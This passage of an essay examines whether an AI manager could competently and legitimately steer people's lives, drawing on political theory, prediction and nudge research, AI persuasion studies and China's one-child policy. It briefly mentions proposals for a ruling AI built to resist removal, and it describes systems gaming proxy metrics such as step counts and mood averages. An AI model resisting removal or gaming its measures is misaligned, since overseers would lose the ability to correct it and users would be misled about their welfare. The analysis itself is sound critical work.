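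Someone dying of a disease that the machine could cure may reasonably care less about having a say in how it rules. Pettit's theory explains what she would lose by accepting the machine's rule, but not how to weigh that loss against her life.

### Courts, central banks and public control

Democracies already give great power to people whom voters can't easily dismiss. A central bank can raise interest rates until a family can't afford its mortgage, and a judge can send someone to prison. Democracies make both independent so that a government can't lower interest rates before an election or jail its opponents. Pettit thinks an independent judiciary is probably necessary to stop a state from picking on individuals, so he can't object to AI managers merely because nobody elected them.

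These institutions have limited tasks, however, and other people can check them. Judges publish their reasons, higher courts can overrule them, and legislatures can often change the law they apply. The US Congress wrote the Federal Reserve's mandate and can rewrite it. The European Central Bank's mandate is harder to change, because that would normally take a treaty amendment ratified by every member state. Removal can be slow and difficult, but it is possible. Some proposals for a ruling AI recommend building it to resist removal, which would make it quite different from these institutions.

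The right to remove a manager has to be usable. If a central bank's governor resigns, other economists can do the job. If a city dismisses its housing caseworkers and relies on an AI for ten years, the council may still have the legal right to switch the system off but have nobody left who can allocate flats. To keep control, the city would have to pay for staff and skills that seem unnecessary while the system works well.

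Pettit wants laws to be general and officials to treat like cases alike, because that stops officials from singling people out. If an AI manager treats each resident differently, a hostile official could punish a critic and call it personalisation. The city could reduce this danger by publishing general rules about which facts may affect a person's treatment, and by having an independent body compare the results for similar people.

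With such controls, Pettit's view permits quite strong direction. An AI could assign school places or set congestion charges, provided citizens can contest its decisions, change its rules and replace it. On his view, a friendly assistant that has never refused a request could be worse, if one company controls it and people can't get housing or medical care without it.

Even when the public controls the state, some people will lose when a decision is made. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for such cases, as when the state decides to build a prison near people's homes. The residents should have good reason to think they were merely unlucky, because a fair process would have produced the same decision even if no official had been hostile to them. Kolodny objects that a public strong enough to control the state could itself dominate individuals. Pettit replies that citizens who vote and protest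 have no joint plan for attacking any one person, just as drivers who follow the rules of the road have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

That reply works less well for a lasting majority. If parents outvote childless people at every election, they can tax childless people more and more without a secret plan. If the resident had an equal vote and could challenge the first such tax in court, she could reasonably call it tough luck. By the fifth, she might reasonably doubt that she was losing mainly because of bad luck.

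## How well machines predict and steer everyday choices

Most arguments for and against a benevolent manager assume that it is competent. Diet, sleep, exercise, spending and job hunting are good areas for testing this, because people deal with them all the time and leave plenty of records. Competence can mean predicting what people will do, changing what they do, or knowing what is good for them, and each ability needs its own evidence. An app might correctly predict that a man will skip the gym tonight without knowing whether he needs the exercise more than the rest. Another app might get him to go by sending enough reminders, without predicting his behavior or knowing what is good for him.

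### Predicting what will happen to people

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a well-known test of whether data can predict lives, a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used a survey that followed families who had a baby in a large American city around 2000, with data collected at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. It opened in 2017, before outsiders could see the results from age 15. Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, along with the age-15 outcomes for half of them. They had to predict six outcomes for other families: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

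The contest scored predictions by

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everybody scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error falls only to √(1 − 0.2), or 89 per cent, of the error from guessing the average. If that guess is typically wrong by 0.70 of a grade point, the best model is wrong by about 0.63.

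A model with four variables, three about the mother and one about circumstances when the child was nine, predicted only somewhat less accurately than the best entries. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the technique. Nearly every team made its largest errors on the same families, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades.

Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, including household income and how often teenagers ate breakfast on school days. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.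 Household income and height were much more predictable, with R² values of 0.53 and 0.62. But the complex models were typically barely better than a regression on a single variable. They seemed to do much better for height, but a child's sex and height ranking at age nine predicted it just as well. These figures are preliminary because the researchers have kept half of the families for a final test.

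Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* to find out why prediction is so hard. Many had children who had done far better or worse than the best model predicted. On a scale from 1 to 4, the model predicted grades of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. A girl they call Bella lost her father after the surveys the model used. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school.

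Software that monitored Charles's laptop might have detected the games within days. A manager with continuous data should therefore predict next week's behaviour better than a survey predicts grades six years ahead. But no description of Bella at nine, however detailed, would have revealed that her father was about to die. A more detailed description of Bella also leaves software with fewer similar people to learn from. If each of the survey's variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

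Newer models are designed to get around this by learning from the order of events in a life. One of them, life2vec, used registry data on six million Danes to predict deaths and other outcomes. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, needed only about 65,000 people from a German survey because they started from a language model that already contained much of the relevant background, such as the link between apprenticeships and vocational certificates. Given someone's history up to a random point, their model correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age at the time in 35.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.0 per cent for the best older method. Most of the gain was in timing, since the model named the event correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the older method. Some events are also easy to guess. For example, almost everyone who starts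 military service is next recorded as finishing it. When the researchers asked when a particular event would happen, the model was wrong by 4.23 years on average, which is a large error for a decision such as whether to sign a two-year lease.

Other outcomes remain close to unpredictable. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best algorithm predicted lifespan from basic social and demographic facts with an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) describes a similar problem with births. Such weak individual predictions are good enough for a pension fund, which needs only averages, but not for an AI manager that tells a particular resident what to do.

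### Imitating a person

Some researchers try to predict people's choices by building a "digital twin", a language model that receives a person's past answers and answers new questions as that person would. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), one set of twins, based on more than 500 answers per person, predicted people's other answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy. That is better than it sounds, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. The twins reached 87.7 per cent of the benchmark set by people's own consistency, which implies that people repeated their own answers only about 82 per cent of the time.

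But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers checked. A manager needs to know how a different default or a larger bonus would change someone's behaviour, and a twin that answers survey questions well may still get this wrong. Officials may not be able to spot the mistakes by intuition, either. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people guessed the results of five experiments, including one on defaults, more accurately for humans than for the humans' digital twins.

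A digital twin can also have a low average error without resembling anyone in particular. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would, and found that many gave answers close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits. Similarly, a sleep app that assumed everyone needs eight hours would be nearly right for most users but wrong for those who need six or nine, who have the most to gain from personal advice.

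### Knowing what would be good for someone

Software that predicted behaviour perfectly would also predict people's mistakes, and might help them make more. If a student keeps asking ChatGPT to do her homework, an assistant that has learned her habits will offer to do the next assignment. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer motives instead. Their system produces an explanation that connects many small observations, such as an overdue assignment, a full calendar and a question about how to get into research. It might infer that the student wants to learn but has taken on too much, so an assistant could reserve study time in her calendar.

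Raters judged these explanations deeper than those of an earlier method (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3) but slightly less accurate on average (1.30 against 1.72). In another test, an assistant observed how 12 people used their computers for at least four days, and the actions it proposed from inferred motives better met their underlying needs. The trial was small, and people may too easily accept a plausible explanation of their own behavior. Even a correct explanation doesn't settle what to do. The student wants to learn and also to keep her other commitments, and someone still has to decide which takes priority.

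Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, discusses the economist B. Douglas Bernheim's version of the distinction between means and ends. Bernheim suggests that outsiders may correct "indirect" judgments about how to get something but should defer to "direct" judgments about what people want for its own sake. Suppose a woman who prefers apples to pears picks a red box, unaware that the apple is in the yellow one. Anyone who knows what is in the boxes can correct her choice of box without questioning her preference for apples.

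Sunstein doubts that policymakers often encounter direct judgments, in which people want something purely for its own sake. Few people want even an apple that way, so a preference for apples might rest on a mistake. He also thinks people's knowledge of their own feelings helps them less than it seems to, because they have to predict how they will feel after a choice, and an outsider with technical expertise may know more about that.

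Bernheim's distinction works well for some decisions about money. One of Sunstein's examples is a busy woman who is eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American payment to low-paid workers, and has long meant to apply but keeps putting it off. A system that filled in the form for her would not need a theory of the good life, since she almost certainly wants the money. Diet is harder because, as Sunstein said in reply to Conly, someone who eats a lot may simply love food. Job search can be harder still, because a man who turns down a better-paid job in another city may have overestimated the rent there, or he may want to live near his mother.

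### When a proxy becomes the target

Since nobody can observe wellbeing directly, designers use a proxy, such as daily steps or reported mood. A proxy may work well until a system starts trying to maximise it. Suppose a woman takes 4,000 steps in an ordinary day and adds *m* minutes of walking at 100 steps a minute. Let the change in her wellbeing be

*W* = 0.6*m* − 0.005*m*²

The first term is the benefit of walking to her health and mood. The second is the harm from lost sleep, sore knees and missed evenings with friends, which grows faster as the walks get longer.

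| Extra walking (minutes) | Daily steps | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 30 | 7,000 | 13.5 |
| 60 | 10,000 | 18 |
| 90 | 13,000 | 13.5 |
| 120 | 16,000 | 0 |
| 150 | 19,000 | −22.5 |

Researchers who studied people like her as they added no more than an hour of walking would find that wellbeing always rose with steps, and might reasonably recommend steps as a measure of it. A system that then maximised steps would push her beyond the range they had studied. By 16,000 steps she would have lost all the wellbeing she had gained, even though the app would be reporting its best results so far.

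The designers could stop rewarding steps beyond 10,000, but that limit is right only for this woman. Someone with arthritis might do best at 6,000. To set each person's limit, the system would need the knowledge of wellbeing that the step count was supposed to replace.

Even when a system asks people directly how they feel, it can raise their reported mood without making anyone happier. Suppose an app has ten users, five who rate their days at 8 out of 10 and five who rate them at 4. The average is 6. If three of the unhappy users get tired of the reminders and delete the app, the average among the remaining seven rises to about 6.9. The app could also raise the average by asking about mood in the evening, if that is when people feel best. Software that tests thousands of variations may find such tricks even if no one intended it to.

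Zhao and colleagues cite research which found that online recommendation systems designed to maximise clicks, viewing time or likes can significantly lower the benefit to users. Job-search software could go wrong in the same way. If an employment office judges the software by the number of applications people send, it will score well by persuading them to send forty careless ones. Whether people still have a job they like a year later is a much better measure, but the results take much longer to collect.

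A partial remedy is to check the system against information it can't influence. An independent body could telephone a random sample of people every year, including those who had stopped using the app, and ask how their lives were going. That would have caught the false rise from 6 to 6.9, but it wouldn't help the app choose what to suggest on a given evening.

### How much nudges change behaviour

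*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of ordinary nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an average person who receives such a nudge ends up ahead of about 67 per cent of those who don't. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked than of nudges that failed. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this bias. The estimate fell to 0.04, which would put the average person ahead of only about 52 per cent, and the true average could have been zero.

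In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos avoided most of the bias from selective publication by obtaining all the trials that two large American nudge units had run, published or not. Their data covered 126 trials and 23 million people. On average, the units' nudges increased the share of people who did what was encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic papers. They attributed about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples had made worse.

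An average effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be useful. If a city sends a million residents a cheap reminder to claim a benefit, 14,000 more of them will claim it. The average also combines very different measures, and a strong default may do far more than a reworded letter. But an AI manager limited to typical nudges would have little control over anyone's life, because it would lead only 14 more people in every 1,000 to make the intended choice.

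Personal data may add less to AI's persuasiveness than enthusiasts and critics expect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether tailoring AI messages makes them more persuasive. In one study, messages that matched a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, while another found that personalisation had only small effects.

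Coaching, which continues for months, may achieve more. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (2025), Mathioudakis and colleagues randomly referred 368 American adults at risk of diabetes to a year-long programme run either by AI or by human coaches. About 32 per cent of each group met a combined target based on weight, exercise and blood sugar. Weight and blood sugar are much more direct measures of health than how often someone opens an app. The trial suggests that AI can do a coach's job in a structured programme with a clear medical purpose. It had no group without coaching, so it can't show how many people would have met the target without it.

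### Persuasion

AI can steer people more strongly through conversation than through reminders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a non-political chat, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and AI systems by about 14.

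The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practising against it and studying their earlier conversations.

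In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

None of this shows that the people who changed their minds were better off. The debaters had voted for the policies they expected to argue most persuasively, which didn't test whether the policies were good. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. The donations may well have helped children, but the experiment didn't test whether giving was good for the donors.

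The same persuasive skill can serve opposite ends. A system that could talk a tired man into taking a second job could probably talk him out of it if instructed differently. Both attempts might succeed, but at most one would give him the better advice. A city could show its AI's influence by counting the residents it had persuaded to change their diets, but to show that the AI had helped them, the city would need to compare their later health and satisfaction with those of similar people the AI had left alone.

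When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

This should reassure people who fear that a single conversation with a machine will permanently change their values. A manager that talks to them every day is more worrying, because it could renew the effect whenever it wore off. Some decisions also last much longer than the persuasion behind them. A man who resigns after a conversation may not get his job back when he changes his mind months later. If the city's assistant persuaded its 29-year-old resident to try for a baby, she could have a child to raise long after she had forgotten its arguments.

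### Two services in Singapore

Singapore's government runs two services that require a planner to know different things. Its National Steps Challenge, which began in 2015, gives people points for walking that they can exchange for vouchers. In the early seasons, steps beyond 10,000 a day earned nothing extra, which limited the danger of rewarding steps without end. *Evaluation of a Population-Wide Mobile Health Physical Activity Program in 696 907 Adults in Singapore* (Yao and colleagues, 2022) found that participants walked more after joining. But they had all chosen to join, and people often join a fitness programme when they have already decided to be more active, so some of the increase might have happened without the vouchers. The programme is easier to defend than the step-maximising app in the example because it is voluntary and most adults would benefit from walking more.

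LifeSG, an app that began in 2018 as Moments of Life, brings together government services that people need at the same stage of life. It first served parents of young children, who could register a birth and apply for the state's payments to new parents without dealing with each agency separately. These parents already had a child, so the government didn't have to predict whether they would or decide whether they should. The government can also judge the service by a simple measure, such as how long the paperwork takes, with little risk that improving the measure will make anyone's life worse.

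Officials could make the same app much more directive by using its records to decide whom to encourage to have a baby. They would need to know which residents wanted children, which of those were delaying by mistake, and whether a message would help. Registering births quickly would give them no evidence about any of this.

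## China's one-child policy and the mathematics of planned births

In 1980 China's government limited most couples to one child, and it kept some form of that limit until 2015. Because it set one limit for nearly everybody, it didn't need to know which couples wanted children or why they were waiting. It wanted slower population growth in order to raise incomes, and Song Jian, a missile scientist, supported the limit with the mathematics that engineers use to steer machines. In *China's one-child policy (1980)*, a chapter in a history of population mathematics, Bacaër (2011) finds it hard to name another mathematical model that has affected society so strongly.

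### From missiles to births

Song specialised in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and other systems. In a guided missile, a controller repeatedly receives readings of speed and pitch and adjusts the steering in response, a loop engineers call feedback. Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics* (2022) describes how the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen wrote a book on controlling complex systems while the United States held him under something close to house arrest. After a prisoner exchange in 1955, he went to China, where he became Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser and Song's patron.

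Song moved into population studies partly because few specialists remained in the field. According to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), Mao's government had nearly destroyed sociology and demography, while most defence scientists had been able to keep working.

*Just One Child*, by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, is the best-known history of what followed. In Matt Ridley's retelling of her account, Song had a beer with the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder at a 1978 control theory congress in Helsinki and heard about his work on population. Olsder dates the conversation to 1975. He told Waning, in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, that a Chinese delegation had turned up unannounced at his university in Twente, and that he brought up his research over a beer after he and Song had run out of things to say. He also remembers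 meeting Song in Helsinki, so the two accounts may describe different occasions. Olsder learned what Song had done with the idea only in 2008, from a journalist who had seen Greenhalgh's book.

### Steering a population

Olsder and his colleague R.C.W. Strijbos had studied an imaginary country without migration, whose planners want to replace one age profile with another as quickly as possible. Olsder and Strijbos, in *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, write *p*(*t*, *r*) for the density of people of age *r* at time *t*, μ(*r*) for the death rate at that age, and *u*(*t*) for the birth rate. Then

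∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂r = −μ(r) p(t, r)

p(t, 0) = u(t)

The first equation means that everyone ages at the same rate and that each age group shrinks only through deaths. The second sets the number of people at age zero equal to the number of births. Births are the only thing the planners control, just as the angle of the fins is the only thing controlled on a missile.

Without further conditions, the planners would cut births at once to the level that maintains the smaller population, then wait one lifespan until everyone born at the old rate had died. But that could leave too few workers in the meantime, so Olsder and Strijbos required people of working age to make up at least a given share of the population at all times. Under this condition, births have to fall in steps. If there are only just enough workers to support everyone else, births can't fall at all. Olsder and Strijbos explicitly left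 aside the social and political problems of getting people to have the planned number of children.

Song's group used the average number of children per woman as its control variable. Bacaër reports that the group projected China's population for different values of this number, using the ages of the population, the death rates and the ages of mothers in 1978.

| Children per woman | Projected population |
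|---|---|
| 3.0 (the 1975 level) | Up to 4.26 billion in 2080 |
| 2.0 | Peak of 1.53 billion around 2050 |
| 1.5 | Peak of 1.17 billion around 2030 |
| 1.0 | Peak of 1.05 billion around 2000, back to the 1978 level by 2025 |

The last row follows from the replacement rate of about 2.1 children per woman. If each woman has one child, each generation is 1 ÷ 2.1, or about 48 per cent, as large as the one before, and the second is about 23 per cent of the original. A generation of 1,000 people would be followed by one of about 476 and then one of about 227.

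In a young country, the total population falls much later than the number of births, because there are many future parents and few old people. Suppose a population of 100 million, in which everyone lives to 90 and has children at about 30, switches permanently to one child per woman.

| Years after the switch | Under 30 (millions) | 30 to 59 | 60 to 89 | Total | Share over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
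| 0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 20% |
| 30 | 23.8 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 103.8 | 29% |
| 60 | 11.3 | 23.8 | 50.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| 90 | 5.4 | 11.3 | 23.8 | 40.5 | 59% |

For the first thirty years the policy seems to work well. Families have fewer children to feed, and the share of people aged 30 to 59 rises from 30 per cent to 48. An official judging by these results would continue the policy. By year 60, most of the population is over 60. Even if every couple returned to replacement level at year 30, the over-60s would still be 51 per cent of the population at year 60, because later births cannot replace the people who were not born in the first thirty years.

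Olsder and Strijbos called their solution "open loop" control, meaning a schedule that planners set in advance and don't adjust as results come in. A missile's controller can correct an error almost at once. China's officials could count births every year, but fewer births in 1981 would not mean fewer workers until about 2000, or fewer people to look after elderly parents until the 2020s or later.

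### The decision of 1980

Song's colleague Li Guangyuan presented the projections at a symposium in Chengdu in December 1979. The group published them in January and sent them to Qian, who recommended them to the head of the birth planning administration. In February the leadership set a ceiling of 1.2 billion people for the year 2000. The *People's Daily* carried the projections in March. In April a commission of politicians and population specialists concluded that China needed a one-child limit to reach Deng Xiaoping's target for income per head. The limit became official in September, with an open letter on the newspaper's front page.

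By the group's own figures, an average of 1.5 children per woman would have kept the population below the 1.2 billion ceiling permanently. The one-child limit came from a second goal. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai report in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) that Song's group put China's ideal population a century later at 700 million or less, which would need a fertility rate closer to one than two. A government might also set the limit at one because it expected many couples to exceed it. Equations for births and deaths can't show that 700 million is the right number of people, and Bacaër makes the same point about the 1.2 billion ceiling.

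Incomes depended less on population size than the commission thought. China had about 1.264 billion people in 2000, well over the ceiling, yet by Bacaër's figures income per head had risen from roughly $200 in 1980 to $1,000. This was Deng's original target, which he had since lowered to $800.

Greenhalgh gives Song a very large part in the decision. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that Song's defence-science resources and his confidence as an elite scientist let him persuade China's leaders that his solution was the only way out. She told Marketplace (2010) that Song "treated people like missiles", because he used identical formulas for both. She also rejects the common American view that the policy was simply the product of a repressive communist regime, and in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003) she traces its core ideas to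 Western science. Chinese state media also credit Song, but they do so as praise. China Daily's *Song Jian* (2008) says his theory helped China's leader formulate the policy.

The chronology counts against the strongest version of this story. Whyte and colleagues point out that China's leaders were already considering a one-child policy in 1978, and that Chen Muhua, who was in charge of tightening birth control, was pushing for one. *China's Population Policy in Historical Context* (White, 2016) reports that urban couples had felt pressure to stop at one child since the mid-1970s, and by 1979 the government was urging couples in general to do so. Olsder also thinks the policy would have come without him, perhaps in another form or at another time.

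So Song probably didn't give the leaders the idea. He seems to have mattered more in the argument over how strict to be, because the leaders wanted fewer births but hadn't settled on a limit. A voluntary policy and a two-child limit were both under discussion. One critic, Liang Zhongtang, argued in key meetings that many rural families found a single child unthinkable. The leaders knew they risked a future shortage of workers, soldiers and people to care for the old, but they put economic growth first. A computer projection that seemed to leave no alternative would have been very useful to those who wanted the strictest limit.

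The mathematics therefore included China's ageing. A model that follows people by age shows how many old people there will be, and the Dutch version even set a minimum for the share of workers. But the equations had no term for what parents wanted or what they might do to get it.

### How officials enforced the limit

Coercion began before the one-child policy. In the 1970s a campaign called "later, longer, fewer" made couples marry late, wait years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Birth planning workers recorded women's contraception and menstrual cycles to detect unauthorised pregnancies early. Some factories had quotas for births. Officials threatened to refuse household registration to a child over the limit, which would deny the child schooling and food rations. In 1979 doctors carried out 30.58 million birth-control operations, counting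 abortions, sterilisations and insertions of intrauterine devices (IUDs), up from 21.72 million the year before.

After 1980 couples needed a permit to have a child legally. Women had regular gynaecological examinations, and officials pressed those with an unplanned pregnancy to have an abortion immediately. In the cities, parents who broke the rules could lose their jobs. In some villages, White writes, officials kept berating women at meetings until they gave in. In the worst cases they forced women onto trucks and took them to the township headquarters for abortions, sterilisations and IUDs.

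Enforcement peaked in 1983, a year in which Whyte and colleagues count 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million IUD insertions. These totals don't separate women who wanted a procedure from those whom officials forced into one. But officials were under such pressure to meet targets that they sterilised many women who had long since finished having children and were already using contraception effectively. Forced abortions continued for decades. In 2012 officials forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion when she was seven months pregnant, and a photograph of her lying in hospital beside her stillborn daughter spread across the Chinese internet.

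Rural parents had practical reasons to resist. A daughter usually married into another village and owed her first duty to her husband's family, so only a son could give his parents some security in old age. People hid until a campaign was over, bribed officials for permits, and sometimes attacked or killed officials. Some killed newborn girls. From the mid-1980s more parents used abortion to avoid having a daughter, which left China with far more boys than girls. Olsder notes that parents preferred sons before the policy, but a limit of one child turned that preference into a reason to abort or kill a daughter. In 1984 the government relaxed the limit and let most rural couples whose first child was a girl have another.

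### How many births the policy prevented

Chinese officials have long claimed that the policy prevented 400 million births, and its defenders cite the figure to show that the suffering achieved something. Whyte and colleagues traced it to a study from the late 1990s for the national birth planning commission. The commission's researchers drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and compared the births it projected with actual births. They calculated that 338 million births had been prevented since 1970. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with births prevented in the 1970s.

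That gave the policy credit for a large decline that came before it, because the total fertility rate had fallen from nearly six around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. After 1980 the rate rose again and fluctuated for most of the decade, partly because officials concentrated on the number of children and neglected the older rule about marrying late, and the average age at marriage dropped by about two years.

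The commission's straight-line projection is a poor estimate of what would have happened without a compulsory programme. Whyte and colleagues compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no such programme. By 1998 the average in those countries had fallen to 21.96 births per thousand people, while the commission's projection for China was 28.43.

This comparison weakens the official claim less than its critics suggest. China's actual birth rate in 1998 was about 15.6 per thousand, so the commission credited birth planning with a gap of 12.8 births per thousand that year. Measured against the 16 countries, the gap is 6.4, half as large but still about 8 million births in a single year. Whyte and colleagues think much of the remainder came from economic growth, which was far faster in China than in those countries, and they point out that China's East Asian neighbours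 reached very low fertility without such abuses. Their argument is strong for the years after 1980 but weaker for the 1970s, when China was still poor and, as they say themselves, coercion played the dominant role. Estimates still differ widely, and Gizmodo reports that some experts put the total since 1970 nearer 100 million.

### If the projections had been right

Some of the harm came from poor science. Greenhalgh and White both describe the data behind the projections as inadequate. According to China Daily, Song warned in 1977 that China would have four billion people by 2050 unless it checked its growth rate, which had averaged 2.5 per cent over ten years, but the rate had already fallen to 1.57 per cent by 1975. A better model might have spared many people this harm, because later research found that a two-child policy with long enough spacing between births could have brought fertility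 to about replacement level.

Suppose Song's group had correctly predicted how parents would respond, how many girls would be missing and how fast the country would age. Officials in 1983 could then have used its model to predict what would happen if ten million women had a second child. But the predictions would not have settled whether officials may force a woman to have an abortion when she is five months pregnant and wants to keep the baby.

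Defenders of the policy could compare her to a taxpayer, who has to pay even though a single payment also makes no noticeable difference to the country. That comparison might justify a modest charge for a second child, if the harm to others were real. It doesn't justify an operation on her body, which no government can undo if it turns out to have been wrong or if her reasons for wanting the child were unusually strong.

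More accurate predictions could have made the coercion worse. Workers tracked menstrual cycles to find pregnancies early, and software that predicted pregnancies from shopping or phone records would have left fewer women time to hide.

Force also spoils the information a planner needs, however good the equations are. Parents had reason to hide children, and local officials had reason not to find them, because they could lose a promotion or their post for missing a birth target. National officials then added an allowance for hidden births, and nobody could be sure of the true figure. The United Nations, relying on official estimates, put China's fertility at 1.77 children per woman for 2005 to 2010 (United Nations 2011). Whyte and colleagues put it at perhaps 1.4 to 1.5 a few years later. A government using the higher figure had less reason to end the limit quickly.

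### The reversal

China's leaders promised when they introduced the policy that it would end after 30 years, according to a Macmillan textbook. It lasted 35 years. The government relaxed it slightly in 2013, announced a two-child limit in 2015 and raised that to three in 2021. Officials now offer parents money to have a second child, after years of fining them for it.

Allowing couples to have more children has had little effect, because it helps only those who want more than the old limit allowed. Marketplace reported as early as 2010 that many couples didn't want two. China's National Bureau of Statistics counted 9.54 million births in 2024 and 7.92 million in 2025. Many of the women now old enough to have children were born under the limit, so there are fewer of them than in their mothers' generation. Births would stay low for years even if each of them had two children.

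## Matchmaking, pregnancy prediction and birth policy today

Most governments that want more births, including China's, now rely on payments and persuasion. Some also use algorithms, mainly to help single people meet. The best-documented example is Tokyo Enmusubi, a matchmaking app that Tokyo's metropolitan government launched in September 2024.

### Tokyo's marriage app

In a 2021 survey of 3,267 Tokyo residents, 67 per cent hoped to marry one day, according to SoraNews24's *Tokyo government's official AI-powered dating app Tokyo Enmusubi has officially launched* (2024). Of those, 69.3 per cent had not taken any steps to find a partner. Tokyo Enmusubi is meant for these people, so it helps its members pursue a goal they already have.

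To join, applicants must live, work or study in Tokyo. Qazinform's *Tokyo bets on AI to help more singles find love* lists what they must supply: proof of identity, an official certificate that they are single, proof of income, a photograph and a signed pledge. They also pay 11,000 yen for two years' membership and attend an online interview. The checks keep out married people and probably discourage anyone who is only mildly interested.

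Members then take a test of their values. The AI compares each person's values with the qualities that others want in a spouse, and recommends partners. It shows how compatible two people are in three stages. NDTV's *Appy Marriages* reports that one member told the city a high rating gives people "the encouragement you need" when they are unsure about meeting someone.

A compatibility rating can encourage people to talk to each other even if it is wrong. In 2014 Christian Rudder, a founder of the dating site OkCupid, described an experiment in which the site told some pairs that they were a 90 per cent match when its own formula put them at 30 per cent. The chance that a first message led to a conversation rose from 10 per cent to 17 per cent. So if highly rated couples get on well, that is weak evidence that the rating measures compatibility.

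By 30 June 2026 about 36,000 people had applied and about 16,000 had completed registration, according to The Straits Times' *Tokyo government dating app achieves 265 marriages*. The app had produced 760 couples in "serious relationships" and 265 marriages, up from 660 and 208 on 20 April. The April figures come from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's press conference slides, *東京都 知事記者会見* (2026), which count a relationship as serious once both people have stopped seeing others and accepting introductions. The count of couples is cumulative, so it doesn't show how many are still together.

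The 265 marriages involve 530 people, or about 3 per cent of registered members. That may be a chance worth taking for someone who had nearly given up on finding a partner. But the effect on Japan's population is tiny, even if all 265 couples have two children and none of them would have married without the app. They would add 530 births over several years, equal to about 0.08 per cent of the 671,236 births to Japanese nationals in 2025. Births fell by 14,937 in 2025 alone, according to AFP's *東京都のAIマッチングシステム「TOKYO縁結び」、265組が成婚*. Offsetting a fall of that size would take nearly 7,500 extra marriages with two children each.

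Private matchmaking is much larger. The marriage agency IBJ claims more than 20,000 marriages in 2025, about 4.1 per cent of the national total, according to 日本時事新聞's *IBJの成婚、国内婚姻の約4％に 50代以上は8年で4倍、国全体はほぼ横ばい* (2026). News On Japan's *Tokyo Spends Big on Matchmaking* reports that Tokyo has set aside about 700 million yen for matchmaking in fiscal 2026, more than double the year before. This budget also pays for social events, so it can't be used to work out the app's cost per marriage.

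### How to find out whether the app works

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government publishes accounts by couples who married through the app and gives each couple 8,888 reward points for theirs, according to slides it released in May. These accounts can't show whether the couples would have married without the app. One woman, who calls herself "Turtle", had been trying to find a husband since her late twenties and joined shortly before she turned 40. Someone so determined might have married through another agency.

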